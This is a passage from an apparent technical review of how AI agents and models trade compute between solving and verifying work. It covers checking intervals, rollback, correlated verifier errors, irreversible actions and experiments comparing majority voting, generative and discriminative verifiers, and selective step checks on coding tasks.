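Zhao and colleagues tested the formula on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with chains of 16 calculations, each using the previous result. In each step, the model multiplied a number by one constant, added a second constant and kept the last 16 digits. It got 4.9% of steps wrong on a calibration set. At that rate, 44.8% of chains should be correct without any checks, and in a separate set of 100 chains, 51 were.

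They then counted a perfect check, run by ordinary code, as 1, 4 and 16 steps. The formula predicted that chains would take the fewest total steps with checks every 4, 8 and 16 steps, respectively, and the measurements agreed in all three cases. When a check counted as 1 step and ran every 4 steps, the formula predicted a total of 24.4 steps per chain, and the measured total was 24.2.

The agreement when checks use the most compute is weak evidence for the formula. A 16-step chain divides evenly only into segments of 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps, and the formula's best interval would be between 11 and 12 steps without that restriction. The predicted compute for checking every 8 steps and every 16 steps differs by less than 1%, so the two were hard to distinguish in the test. The measured number of attempts is more informative. The formula predicted 1.05 attempts per segment with a check every step,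 1.22 with one every 4 steps and 2.23 with one every 16 steps, and the measured averages were 1.05, 1.21 and 2.08.

The final test compared whole policies, with 100 new chains for each. The candidates included running without checks, taking several samples of each step, checking each step, rolling back failed segments, and combining step checks with rollback. The target was a failure rate of at most 10%. A decision rule fixed in advance selected rollback with a check every 4 steps. This policy used the least compute of those that met the target. It failed on one chain in 100 and used compute equivalent to 25.2 steps per chain, exactly as forecast.

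These chains suit the formula unusually well. Before each check, ordinary code combined the constants for the whole segment into a single equivalent calculation, so checking four steps was as easy as checking one. Zhao and colleagues did not count the compute this took. An operator can't normally combine four steps of software development in this way.

They also ran chains of 16 linked maths problems, with a verifier accepting or rejecting each answer. With this system, all 70 chains were right at every link, compared with 64 of 70 when the model worked through the whole chain in one call. The two systems also differed in other ways, so the checks may account for only part of the improvement.

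The formula assumes a constant error rate ε, but error rates on the calculation chains varied sharply from one point in a chain to another. If the chance of an error at each step always stays between two limits, whatever happened at earlier steps, the expected compute lies between the formula's values at those limits. For an agent that checks every 10 steps, with each check using as much compute as one step, an error rate that varies between 0.5% and 2% gives an expected total between 1.16 and 1.35 times the compute of an error-free run without checks.

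The limits must also hold after a rollback, which is a more demanding condition. Rollback helps with slips that a fresh attempt is likely to avoid. But a systematic mistake, such as misreading the instructions, will probably recur on later attempts, and the agent may redo the same segment until its budget runs out.

### When the cost of a check depends on how much it covers

The square-root law assumes that each check takes the same amount of compute, however much work it covers. This is nearly true of running a fixed set of tests on a program, but a reviewer that reads every step since the last check needs about twice as much compute for twice as many steps.

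If all the compute a check uses is proportional to the work it covers, the agent should check after every step. Reviewing a stretch of work then takes the same total compute whether the agent does it in one go or in ten pieces, and frequent checks waste less work when something goes wrong. If checking uses *v* units of compute per step covered, the expected compute for each step of the task is (1 + *v*)·e^(β*k*), which rises with *k*.

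Most reviews probably have a fixed part, such as reading the instructions, and a part that grows with the work. Zhao and colleagues show that if a check uses *v* + η*k* compute, the square-root law still gives the best interval with *c* replaced by *v*/(1 + η). The growing part changes the interval only modestly but can add a lot to the monitoring overhead. For example, if a check uses 1 unit of compute plus 0.5 for each step it covers, and the error rate is 1%, the per-step part shortens the best interval from 9 or 10 steps to about 8 and raises the overhead from about 11% to about 63%.

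More reliable agents would reduce only the fixed part of that overhead. If the reviewer must read all the work, and reading it takes half the compute that producing it did, the overhead can't fall below 50% however rarely the agent makes mistakes. To go lower, the operator has to use a reviewer that needs less compute or accept the risk of leaving some of the work unchecked.

### Repeated checks and shared blind spots

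To make up for imperfect checks, an operator can run several on each step and accept the step only if it passes all of them. Let *d* and *f* again be the probabilities of an alarm on faulty and on sound work. If the checks make their mistakes independently, the odds that an accepted step is wrong after *t* checks are

ε/(1 − ε) × ((1 − *d*)/(1 − *f*))^*t*

Each extra check multiplies the odds by the same factor, which is less than 1 as long as *d* is larger than *f*. With *d* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.1, the factor is 0.22.

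False alarms increase the compute that checking requires. A sound step passes all *t* checks with probability (1 − *f*)^*t*, so each added check makes the agent discard more sound steps. On average, the compute for each accepted step is (1 + *tc*) divided by the probability that an attempt passes. Longer tasks need more checks per step to reach the same overall reliability, so the number of attempts grows faster than the length of the task. With the values above, a task ten times as long needs roughly twelve times as many attempts.

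The formula fails when the checks share blind spots. Suppose the verifier still misses 20% of faults on average, but a tenth of all faults are of a kind it never notices, and it misses only one in nine of the others. A second check by the same verifier will miss that tenth again. Zhao and colleagues give a general formula for cases where the chance of missing a fault varies from one piece of work to another. The table applies both formulas to an agent with a 5% error rate per step, where each check uses a fifth as much compute as a step.

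| Checks per step | Compute per accepted step | Wrong steps accepted, independent checks | 100-step tasks with no errors | Wrong steps accepted, shared blind spot | 100-step tasks with no errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 5.00% | 0.6% | 5.00% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 1.39 | 1.16% | 31% | 1.16% | 31% |
| 2 | 1.81 | 0.26% | 77% | 0.72% | 49% |
| 3 | 2.31 | 0.06% | 94% | 0.73% | 48% |
| 4 | 2.89 | 0.01% | 99% | 0.80% | 45% |

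The compute figures assume independent checks, but the figures for checks with a shared blind spot differ by less than 1%. Four independent checks per step make an agent that almost always fails reliable, for less than three times the compute. When the checks share a blind spot, the second check helps much less, and the third and fourth make the results slightly worse. Each extra check rejects another tenth of the sound work but none of the faults in the blind spot, so those faults make up a growing share of the work that passes.

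An operator who measures only the average miss rate cannot tell these two cases apart, since they look identical with one check. Planting errors to test the verifier may not help either, because in the GPT-6 Astra experiments the verifier accepted natural and planted errors at different rates. A different kind of check, such as running the program after reading it, is more likely to catch what the first one missed.

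Frequent quick checks also work well alongside occasional thorough ones. Zhao and colleagues give an example of a 1,020-step task with a 5% error rate. The quick check takes 0.2 steps, misses 1% of faults and rejects 5% of sound work, while the thorough check takes 2 steps and makes no mistakes.

| Policy | Compute per step of the task |
|---|---|
| Thorough check every 5 steps | 1.81 |
| Two cheap checks on every step | 1.63 |
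| One cheap check on every step, thorough check every 51 steps | 1.41 |

Combining the two light checks with a thorough one uses the least compute and guarantees a correct result, whereas the light checks alone leave a failure rate of up to 5%. The light checks remove most errors before the agent builds on them, so it can wait ten times as long before running a thorough check.

### When the checker can locate the first error

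Rolling back a whole segment is wasteful if the checker can find the step that went wrong. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, model this case for a human user supervising an agent. At each checkpoint the user confirms whether the current state is right. If it isn't, the user goes through the steps since the last checkpoint to find the first mistake and corrects it, and the agent redoes the work from there. They use dynamic programming to choose the checkpoints that minimise the total time spent on confirming, finding and correcting mistakes, and redoing work.

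When an agent redoes only part of a segment after an error, it can go longer between checks. In a simulated 16-step image-editing task, confirming a state took 10 seconds, inspecting a step took 3 and redoing a step took 10. At an error rate of 1%, the best plan was a single check at the end, whereas the square-root law, with a check taking as long as a step, would suggest checking every 9 or 10 steps. When the agent got 30% or more of its steps wrong, the best plan was to check after nearly every step. The formula for whole-segment rollback gives a similar result, with a check after every step once the error rate exceeds 25%.

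Zhou and colleagues' model also lets the error rate vary from step to step. In one version of the same task, they put four difficult steps with a 25% error rate between easier stretches with rates of 10% and 5%. The best schedule placed more checks in the difficult stretch. When later confirmations took longer, the best schedule spaced checks further apart towards the end. For tasks with uniform steps, the planned schedule was only slightly better than random checks at the best average frequency, though experiments with agents suggest that timing can matter more than frequency.

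They tried the schedules on 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent as it shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with intermediate checks and 265 seconds with one check at the end, a saving of 13.5%. Intermediate checks saved about 29% of the time when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. These figures probably overstate the saving in normal use, because every trial in the comparison contained an error. At the error rates used to plan the checks, about a third of tasks would contain no error, and intermediate checks would only slow those tasks down.

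Each confirmation also took 38% less time under the intermediate schedule, because users had fewer steps to think about. For these users, the time a check took grew with the amount of work it covered, which favours shorter intervals than a fixed checking time would.

### Errors that cannot be undone

Every model so far assumes that the agent can return to an earlier state. Rollback restores the agent's files and memory, but it does not recall a sent email or reverse a payment to a stranger.

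Some errors do more harm the longer they last. Suppose a billing agent picks up a wrong price and sends out an incorrect invoice at every step until the next check. If each invoice does as much damage as *h* steps of wasted compute, an error that lasts half an interval on average adds about ε*hk*/2 to the cost of each step. The best interval then shrinks to about

*k* ≈ √(*c* / (ε·(1 + *h*/2)))

For *c* = 1 and ε = 1%, the interval between checks is 10 steps when errors are harmless. If *h* is 100, the interval falls to one or two steps.

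Other errors do all their damage at once, so the check has to come before the action. The break-even rule for a single check still gives its value, but the error rate must cover everything since the last check that passed. If the agent makes a mistake in 1% of steps, an action at the tenth step after that check has a 9.6% chance of being wrong or relying on earlier mistakes. If a wrong action does as much harm as 1,000 wasted steps, the expected loss without a check is 96 steps. A perfect check of the proposed action would take 1 step, plus about 1 more on average to redo rejected work.

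An agent should therefore space its checks unevenly. It can use the square-root interval for reversible work and add a check before any irreversible action with high enough stakes. At an error rate of 0.01%, the expected loss in this example falls to 1 step, about as much compute as the extra check uses. Zhou and colleagues suggest requiring checks before high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's estimated accuracy. This would sometimes waste a check on a very reliable agent, but it protects the operator if the estimate is wrong.

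### The cost of deciding how much to check

Working out the best amount of checking also takes computation. An agent could then ask how much computation to spend on that decision, how much to spend on answering that question, and so on indefinitely.

For some problems, even the first of these decisions takes too much computation to make perfectly. *Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions* deals with an agent that must decide which conditions of its plan to keep checking as it acts, using sensors that can be wrong. Even for plans of only three steps, an exact solution was very hard to compute with the best algorithms of the time. The paper proposes solving the problem separately for each condition and combining the answers into an approximate policy.

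Horvitz and Breese deal with the regress by using a top level that takes a small, constant time, *t*ₘₘ. It is 0.01 seconds in their example, because the program finds the best split by putting a few numbers into a formula. Because this time is so short and fixed, no further level is needed to control it. Hansen and Zilberstein do most of the computation in advance by building a table. This takes computation proportional to the number of time steps multiplied by the square of the number of quality levels. With 100 time steps and 20 quality levels, that is about 40,000 operations, done once. Each decision then only requires looking up an entry.

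Under the square-root law, a rough answer is usually good enough, which is another reason to stop early. Take a 1,000-step task with a 1% error rate and a check that uses as much compute as one step. With the best interval, a check every 10 steps, the task takes 1,216 steps in total. Checking every 5 steps adds about 46 steps to that total, and checking every 20 adds about 67. If the interval is already within that range, even a perfect method of choosing it would save at most about 67 steps, so the method isn't worth running if it uses more compute than it saves. An operator can be wrong about the error rate by a factor of four and still choose an interval within a factor of two of the best.

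Large mistakes in estimating the error rate are more serious, and underestimating it is much worse than overestimating it. If an operator assumes a 5% error rate when the true rate is 0.01%, the agent checks every 4 steps instead of every 100 and uses about 23% extra compute. If the operator assumes 0.01% when the true rate is 5%, the agent checks every 100 steps, almost never completes a segment correctly, and uses over 100 times as much compute as it would with the right interval. An operator who doesn't know how reliable an agent is should begin with frequent checks, and Zhou and colleagues describe a way to adjust them that takes little compute. Their system would start with a cautious estimate for each kind of step, count successes and failures as the agent works, and lengthen the interval as the record improves.

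## Experiments: dividing a fixed budget between solving and checking

The formulas so far assume that we already know how accurate a check is and how much compute it uses. Researchers have measured both on maths, science and programming problems with known answers, which let them calculate how much compute each extra correct answer takes.

An operator can use extra compute on such a problem in two main ways. The model can solve the problem many times and submit its most common answer. This method, called self-consistency or majority voting, needs no checker and works because correct solutions reach the same answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different ones. Alternatively, in generative verification, the model writes fewer solutions and checks each one in writing, ending with a verdict. The operator then submits the solution with the best verdicts. This method can pick a correct answer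 even when a wrong one is more common, which voting can't do, but a written check can take more compute than another attempt at the problem.

### Counting the checker's compute

Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared the two methods at equal compute. The same model did the solving and the checking, so they only had to count the tokens it wrote. If a model writes *S* solutions and *V* checks of each, the total compute is

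*C* = *S*(1 + λ*V*)

where one unit is the compute for a single solution and λ is the length of a check divided by the length of a solution. Voting has *V* = 0. Singhi and colleagues set λ to 2 for models they had trained to check, which could write up to 2,048 tokens per check and 1,024 per solution. For models that they only prompted to check, λ was 1.

Take a budget of 128 units with λ = 2, on a problem that the model solves in 5% of its attempts.

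| Checks per solution | Solutions the budget allows | Share of compute used for checking | Chance that at least one solution is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 128 | 0% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 42 | 67% | 88% |
| 4 | 14 | 89% | 51% |
| 8 | 7 | 94% | 30% |
| 32 | 1 | 98% | 5% |

Without checks, about six of the model's 128 attempts reach the right answer, so a wrong answer can easily get more votes. Checks could pick out those six, but with eight checks per solution, the budget covers only seven solutions, and 70% of the time none of them is right. With 32 checks per solution, the model can write only one solution, so the checks can't change what the operator submits.

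Earlier studies compared the methods at the same number of solutions, which leaves out the compute used for checking (the λ*V* term) and makes checking look more efficient than it is. With 32 checks per solution, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B matched voting with a quarter as many solutions. But each of those solutions took 65 units of compute, including its checks, so the total was about 16 times as much as voting used.

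Singhi and colleagues tested this model on 128 problems from MATH, a collection of high-school competition problems. They trained a copy of it to check solutions, using example checks written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, and tried up to 256 solutions with up to 32 checks of each. Voting stopped improving at around 128 solutions. Checking needed 8 times as much compute to match voting, and 128 times as much to beat voting's best result by 3.8%. That 128-fold figure is close to the most the experiment could measure, because 256 solutions with 32 checks each use 130 times the compute of 128 unchecked solutions.

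The same pattern appeared with other models and on harder problems from AIME, a high-school maths competition, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model and problems | Compute to match voting | Best gain over voting | Compute for that gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 8× | 3.8% | 128× |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME 2024 | 16× | nearly double | 256× |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, MATH | 64× | 5.4% | 512× |
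| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH | 4× | 1.7% | 64× |
| Llama-3.3-70B, GPQA-Diamond | not reported | 2.5% | 256× |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 4× | 2.5% | 16× |

Voting won at low budgets in every row, which strongly supports the main finding. The gains at high budgets are less certain because the problem sets were small. On the 64 GPQA questions, for example, 2.5% is fewer than two questions.

Checking helped most on hard problems. On the hardest level of MATH, its success rate was up to 30% higher than voting's in relative terms. This is probably because a model is more likely to give the same right answer repeatedly when a problem is easy, which leaves little room to improve on voting.

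The quality of the checker also mattered. Good results usually required at least 32 checks per solution, which suggests that a single check was unreliable. The trained checker reached the same accuracy as the prompted one with up to 16 times less compute, so a better checker could lower the budget at which checking becomes worthwhile.

### How the best split changes with the budget

Once a budget is large enough for checking to be worthwhile, the operator has to decide how to split it between more solutions and more checks of each. Singhi and colleagues found the most accurate combination at each budget and fitted power laws to the results. For Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, the best number of solutions grew as *C*^0.57 and the best number of checks per solution as *C*^0.39, where *C* is the compute budget. With ten times the compute, the best split therefore has about 3.7 times as many solutions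 and 2.5 times as many checks of each.

The exponents for solutions and checks were 0.75 and 0.32 for Qwen-2.5-7B, and 0.69 and 0.43 for Llama-3.3-70B. Singhi and colleagues summarise this as solutions growing 1.5 to 2 times as fast as checks. That range refers to the ratio of the exponents, though the ratio for Qwen is 2.3.

As the budget grows, a larger share of it should still go to checking. *V* is the number of checks per solution, so the total number of checks is *S* × *V*. For Llama-3.1-8B, this total grows as *C*^0.96, faster than the number of solutions. If ten times the compute raises *V* from 4 to 10, checking's share of the budget rises from 89% to 95%.

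The exponents also transfer poorly to other settings. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) tested a version of the Llama-3.1-8B rule and other simple policies on public results from maths, science and programming tasks. Every fixed rule fell at least 2.5 percentage points short of the best split in at least one setting. The paper instead proposes running a small pilot on problems with known answers to measure how often the solver is right and how often the verifier accepts wrong answers, then calculating the best split from those figures. This method came within 0.8 points of the best split in each of the main tests.

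### Checks that use less compute

Voting's advantage at low budgets depends on λ, and a checker that writes no text can make λ very small. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, 2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to read a solution and output a single score. The solver was a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Scoring 32 of its solutions to an AIME 2025 problem took 2% of the compute used to write them. Writing one check of each solution with a generative verifier the same size as the solver took more than 1.5 times the compute used to write the solutions.

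The scores were not good enough to replace voting. A single attempt was right 51.9% of the time, and voting over 32 attempts raised this to 66.6%. Submitting the solution with the highest score gave only 60.8%, because the scorer sometimes rated a wrong solution highest. The best method combined the average score for each answer with the number of solutions that reached it, and got 69.1%. Generative checks did better only when the budget exceeded the compute needed to generate roughly 35 solutions.

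Another approach is to vary the effort of each check. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Solve-Detect-Verify*, trained a verifier that first runs several quick checks of a solution. If enough of them agree, it accepts their verdict; otherwise it runs one or more slow checks. To save compute on solving, the system also pauses the solver when it writes a hesitation word such as "hmm" and tests whether the solution is already complete. If the verifier then finds an error, the solver tries once more, using the verifier's comments.

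Stopping early reduced the solver's output tokens by 57% on a set of Chinese olympiad problems, but accuracy fell from 55.5% to 44.4%. Adding the verifier, with eight quick checks, restored the original accuracy and still used 20% fewer tokens than the solver alone. On AIME 2024, the full system raised accuracy from 56.6% to 73.3% with 4% fewer tokens. AIME has 30 problems a year, so this is a gain of five problems. Zhong and colleagues counted only output tokens, which leaves out the compute the verifier used to read each solution. They also report that their system needs about a quarter as many solutions as other methods, but that comparison leaves out the compute used for checking.

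Token counts can hide even larger differences when the verifier is bigger than the solver. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) checks each step as the solution is being written. The system proposes a step, and two verifiers score it. One estimates whether the step is correct, and the other whether the solution is still likely to reach the right answer. Higher scores make the system more likely to keep the step. If it rejects the step, it proposes another, up to a limit of five. It writes five solutions this way and takes a vote.

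The following results cover five problem sets, with a 1.5-billion-parameter solver and verifiers based on a 7-billion-parameter model.

| Method | Average accuracy | Tokens per problem | Compute per problem (trillion operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 47.9% | 587 | 2.1 |
| Vote over 5 attempts | 53.0% | 2,928 | 9.1 |
| Vote over 25 attempts | 56.2% | 14,778 | 44.6 |
| Verifier-guided steps, then vote | 63.1% | 15,179 | 290.2 |
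| Keep only the steps with the highest correctness scores | 46.0% | 19,837 | 338.9 |

The guided method and the vote over 25 attempts used nearly the same number of tokens, but the guided method used 6.5 times as much compute. With that much compute, voting could use about 160 attempts, but Fadeeva and colleagues did not include this in the comparison. Going from 5 attempts to 25 added 3.2 points. If voting kept improving at that rate, it would reach about 60% with 160 attempts. The guided method would probably still score higher, but its lead would be about half as large.

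The last row of the table shows the risk of trusting a verifier too much. The system kept the partial solutions with the highest correctness scores, and did slightly worse than a single unchecked attempt while using about 160 times the compute. One reason is that a step can be correct without bringing the solution closer to the answer. In one example, the solver kept correctly calculating more terms of a sequence and never got to the proof.

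Fadeeva and colleagues also tried the guided method with much smaller verifiers, of about 19 million parameters each. In one configuration, it used 28% less compute than voting over 25 attempts and was about as accurate, at 55.0% compared with 55.5%. On questions about everyday knowledge, however, voting was more accurate, at 47.8% compared with 41.1%.

### Newer tests of self-checking

*Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) tested seven methods on two sets of maths problems, using Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The methods included planning first, debating with other copies of the model, and criticising and rewriting an answer. The paper compared each with voting at the same number of generated tokens. No method was reliably better than voting in any of the 36 comparisons. Ten comparisons showed a method doing reliably worse, and all ten involved methods in which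 the model inspected its own output. Only two of those ten differences remained significant after a correction for the number of comparisons.

One of Mirzaei's tests separates the quality of the checking from the amount of compute. The model wrote eight solutions and picked the one it judged best, and Mirzaei compared that choice with the most common answer among the same eight (voting). With the smallest model, voting was more accurate by 8.0 points on one set of problems and 11.3 on the other. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the gaps were 2.0 and 1.3 points, small enough to be due to chance. Larger models seem to be better at choosing among their own answers, but choosing still took extra tokens and did not beat voting. Rewriting still hurt accuracy even with the largest model, where the two methods that always revised their answers scored 3.6 to 10.1 points below voting.

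In *Think Again or Think Longer?*, Dip, Zhou and Zhang (2026) compared checking with a longer first attempt, using a newer reasoning model, Qwen3-4B. For the check, they asked the model to test its answer in at least two ways and change it only if a test failed.

| Problems | Policy | Accuracy | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | One attempt, limit of 4,096 tokens | 59.0% | 4,313 |
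| MATH-500 | Same attempt, then always check | 75.5% | 8,125 |
| MATH-500 | One attempt, limit of 8,192 tokens | 76.0% | 5,124 |
| CommonsenseQA | One attempt, limit of 4,096 tokens | 76.5% | 2,234 |
| CommonsenseQA | Same attempt, then always check | 72.3% | 4,794 |
| CommonsenseQA | Vote over 5 attempts | 78.4% | 11,343 |

On MATH-500, many first attempts failed because they ran out of tokens. Checking seemed to add 16.5 points, but a higher token limit fixed these failures with far less compute. Dip and colleagues therefore advise operators to set an appropriate token limit for the first attempt before adding checks.

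On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, checking made the model less accurate. It turned right answers into wrong ones on 5.9% of the questions, more often than it fixed wrong ones. In the break-even formula, these changes are the needless repairs that break sound work. Checking every answer also lowered accuracy on easy grade-school maths problems, from 95.7% to 94.6% among attempts the model had finished within the limit.

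Reasoning models may gain little from a separate self-check because they already check their work while solving. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) offers this explanation for its results with Qwen3 and DeepSeek models. Checking helped least when a model checked its own solutions, more when a related model did, and most when the checker came from a different family of models. Strong solvers were also more likely to accept a wrong solution if they or a related model had written it. An operator who uses a written check should therefore consider another developer's model. *V₁* (2026) found that models judged their own solutions much better when comparing them in pairs than when rating them one at a time.

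Different models can still share blind spots. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to MATH-500 problems fooled at least six of eight language-model judges. In such cases, a majority vote can be a worse check than a single judge. Suppose half of all answers are right, and each judge accepts a right answer 90% of the time and a typical wrong one 70% of the time. With one judge, 56% of the accepted answers are right. With a very large panel, nearly every answer gets a majority, so that share falls to about 50%. Iyengar proves that extra judges lower the share whenever they increase acceptances of wrong answers by a larger factor than acceptances of right ones. This happened with real judges on MATH-500 but not on GPQA.

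Making more attempts also has limits. Llama-3-8B solves MATH problems 27% of the time on average. From the model's actual success rates, Iyengar estimates that ten attempts would include a right answer for 61% of the problems. That figure would be 96% if every problem were equally hard, but the model almost never solves about a third of them. Even with enough attempts to find a right answer to 98% of the problems, voting picked it only about 43% of the time.

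### When a wrong answer does harm

All these comparisons score a wrong answer the same as no answer, but in practice a faulty program can do far more damage than a missing one. *Inference Scaling fLaws* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) examines this problem for models that keep writing programs until one passes a set of tests.

For any one task, let *a* be the probability that an attempt is right and passes the tests, and *w* the probability that it is wrong and passes. Iyengar shows that the chance of submitting a right program after up to *K* attempts is

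*a*/(*a* + *w*) × (1 − (1 − *a* − *w*)^*K*)

The second factor, the chance that anything passes, approaches 1 as *K* grows. More attempts don't raise the first factor, the share of passing programs that are right, so it sets a ceiling on accuracy. Stroebl and colleagues found that this ceiling was lower for weaker models, many of which could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts.

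Suppose that a right program earns 1, a wrong one loses 4, and submitting nothing earns 0. On a single task, the model should try only if *a* is more than 4 times *w*. In that case, more attempts always help, ignoring the compute they use. But an operator usually has a mixture of tasks and can't tell in advance which ones meet this condition.

Suppose the tests pass 90% of correct programs and 20% of wrong ones. 80% of the tasks are easy and the rest are hard, and the model gets 90% of its attempts right on easy tasks and 10% on hard ones. The average reward per task is 0.46 with one attempt, 0.47 with two and 0.42 with three, and it falls towards 0.24 as the number of attempts grows. The model finishes most of the easy tasks on the first attempt, so further attempts go mainly to hard tasks, where two-thirds of the programs that pass are wrong. If all the tasks were hard, it would be best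 to make no attempts.

Stroebl and colleagues found the same effect on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. They had models write 200 programs for each task, used the original tests as the verifier, and used a much more thorough set of tests to determine which programs were correct. They treated compute as free. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they charted. When the penalty was high enough, the best number was zero. At low penalties it was much higher for some models, because their share of wrong submissions rose more slowly with each attempt.

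These models are now old, and more capable ones will have fewer tasks on which they usually fail. But tests may also catch a smaller share of their wrong programs. On three sets of programming problems, Iyengar found that a wrong program was more likely to pass if it came from a more capable model. So a better model does not necessarily make "retry until the tests pass" safe for an agent that writes payment software.

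Penalizing wrong answers also changes how voting compares with checking. Voting always produces an answer unless the operator sets a minimum majority, whereas a checker can reject every candidate. That is an advantage when errors are serious, but the compute-matched experiments don't measure it. Operators therefore can't use these experiments to decide how much compute to spend on preventing harm, particularly harm to others.

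The experiments also use short problems, where the model can start again and the operator can count matching answers. Two correct changes to a large program will rarely be identical, so a simple vote won't work. Singhi and colleagues' formula leaves out the compute needed to read the work being checked, which is small for a solution of 1,024 tokens but not for an agent's history on a long task. Experiments on single-answer problems also can't measure the value of catching a mistake before an agent builds on it.

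## Experiments: agents that check their work on long tasks

An agent repairing a large program may take 40 or 50 steps, each relying on files and conclusions from earlier ones. The operator has to decide which of these steps should include a check.

### How errors carry forward

On long tasks, a model becomes more likely to make mistakes when its history contains its own earlier ones, even if the later steps don't use the faulty results. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls this self-conditioning. Telling the model to verify its work did not fully fix the problem and used more tokens per turn. Showing one model, Gemma3 12B, only its most recent turns helped considerably, but this works only when later steps don't depend on much earlier ones.

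Some runs also fail suddenly. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, describes a test in which agents ran a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it got stuck in a loop and rarely recovered. These breakdowns were not clearly related to how full the model's context was. An average error rate would be of little use to an operator here, because the agent makes few mistakes before a breakdown and gets almost everything wrong afterward.

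### Choosing which steps to check

In *SWE-VERIFIER*, Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of choosing which steps to check on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. Their agent ran on MiniMax-M2.7, a large model. At a checked step, the model proposed five possible next actions instead of one, compared them and chose one to carry out. The check came before the action, so the agent had nothing to undo. So that checks could target particular stages of the work, a second model labelled each step as exploring, fixing, validating or closing out the task.

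| Steps checked | Share of steps | Tasks solved | Cost relative to no checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.5% | 1.00× |
| Every step | 100% | 76.0% | 2.32× |
| Every fifth step | 21% | 75.0% | 1.39× |
| Exploring | 41% | 76.0% | 1.68× |
| Fixing | 9% | 76.2% | 1.35× |
| Validating | 33% | 76.4% | 1.97× |
| Closing out | 4% | 76.6% | 1.29× |

Of the six schedules, checking only near the end solved the most tasks and cost the least, although the costs exclude the model that labelled the steps. The differences in tasks solved are too small to rank the schedules. Checking only near the end scored 1.6 points higher than checking every fifth step, a difference of eight tasks, but each schedule was run only once, and the three runs without checks had a standard deviation of 1.4 points.

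In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) also used these 500 problems. They ran each agent ten times without changing anything, and the gap between an agent's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), their analysis implies that detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs and detecting a 1-point gain takes about 36. The cost differences are much larger, so the safest reading of the table is that checking every step more than doubled the cost with no detectable benefit.

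One drop in performance was larger than the noise. When Zou and colleagues told the model that a verifier would choose among its proposals and asked it for varied alternatives, the share of tasks solved fell to 70.2% with three proposals and 69.2% with five. With these instructions, the model worked differently, particularly as it moved from exploring the problem to fixing it.

A small verifier did about as well as the large model judging its own proposals. With three proposals at nearly every step, the agent solved 76.0% of tasks when the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-4B judged them, using 1.28 times the compute of an unchecked agent. When MiniMax-M2.7 judged its own proposals, it solved 76.2% using 2.16 times the compute. In a later comparison, the small verifier did better, 76.4% to 75.3%, and again used less compute. Both differences in accuracy could be due to chance. Zou and colleagues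 count the small model's own compute as zero, so the figures for the small verifier are somewhat too low.

The finished system combines the two ideas. A small model, a trained version of Qwen3.5-4B, scores each action the agent proposes. If the score is high, the agent goes ahead. Otherwise, the agent proposes alternatives and the small model picks one.

| Agent's model | Checks | Share of steps | Tasks solved | Relative cost |
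|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 | None | 0% | 75.5% ± 1.4 | 1.00× |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | Every step, by the same model | 100% | 75.3% ± 1.9 | 3.35× |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | Selected steps, by the small model | 3.4% | 77.2% ± 0.9 | 1.09× |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | None | 0% | 72.6% ± 0.5 | 1.00× |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Every step, by the same model | 100% | 72.7% ± 0.9 | 3.99× |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Selected steps, by the small model | 3.6% | 74.3% ± 1.0 | 1.13× |

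These figures average three runs. The gains from selective checking are about 1.8 and 2.5 times their standard errors, so neither is conclusive alone. The DeepSeek result is the more reliable test, because Zou and colleagues tuned the score threshold on some of the same problems for MiniMax but not for DeepSeek. All four versions of the selective verifier also beat the unchecked agent on both models. A real gain is likely, but its size is uncertain. If the measured gains are accurate, each extra solved task cost as much as about five unchecked runs with MiniMax and eight with DeepSeek, whereas an unchecked agent needs about 1.3 runs per solved task on average.

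Lowering the threshold for a check did not help. On 202 of the problems, chosen because their outcomes varied more, the agent solved 68.5% without checks, 72.3% when one trained verifier intervened in about 0.5% of steps, and 67.2% when it intervened in every step. Zou and colleagues suggest that the verifier had learned in training to compare very different actions, whereas the agent's proposals often differed only slightly.

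Checks could in principle pay for themselves by preventing detours. Checking every step shortened runs by up to 17% with MiniMax and 19% with DeepSeek. But Zou and colleagues calculate that, at typical token prices, runs would have to be 42% shorter to break even if the verifier were free, and 66% shorter if the agent's own model did the judging. When the agent checks only 5% of its steps, the required reductions fall to 3% and 9%.

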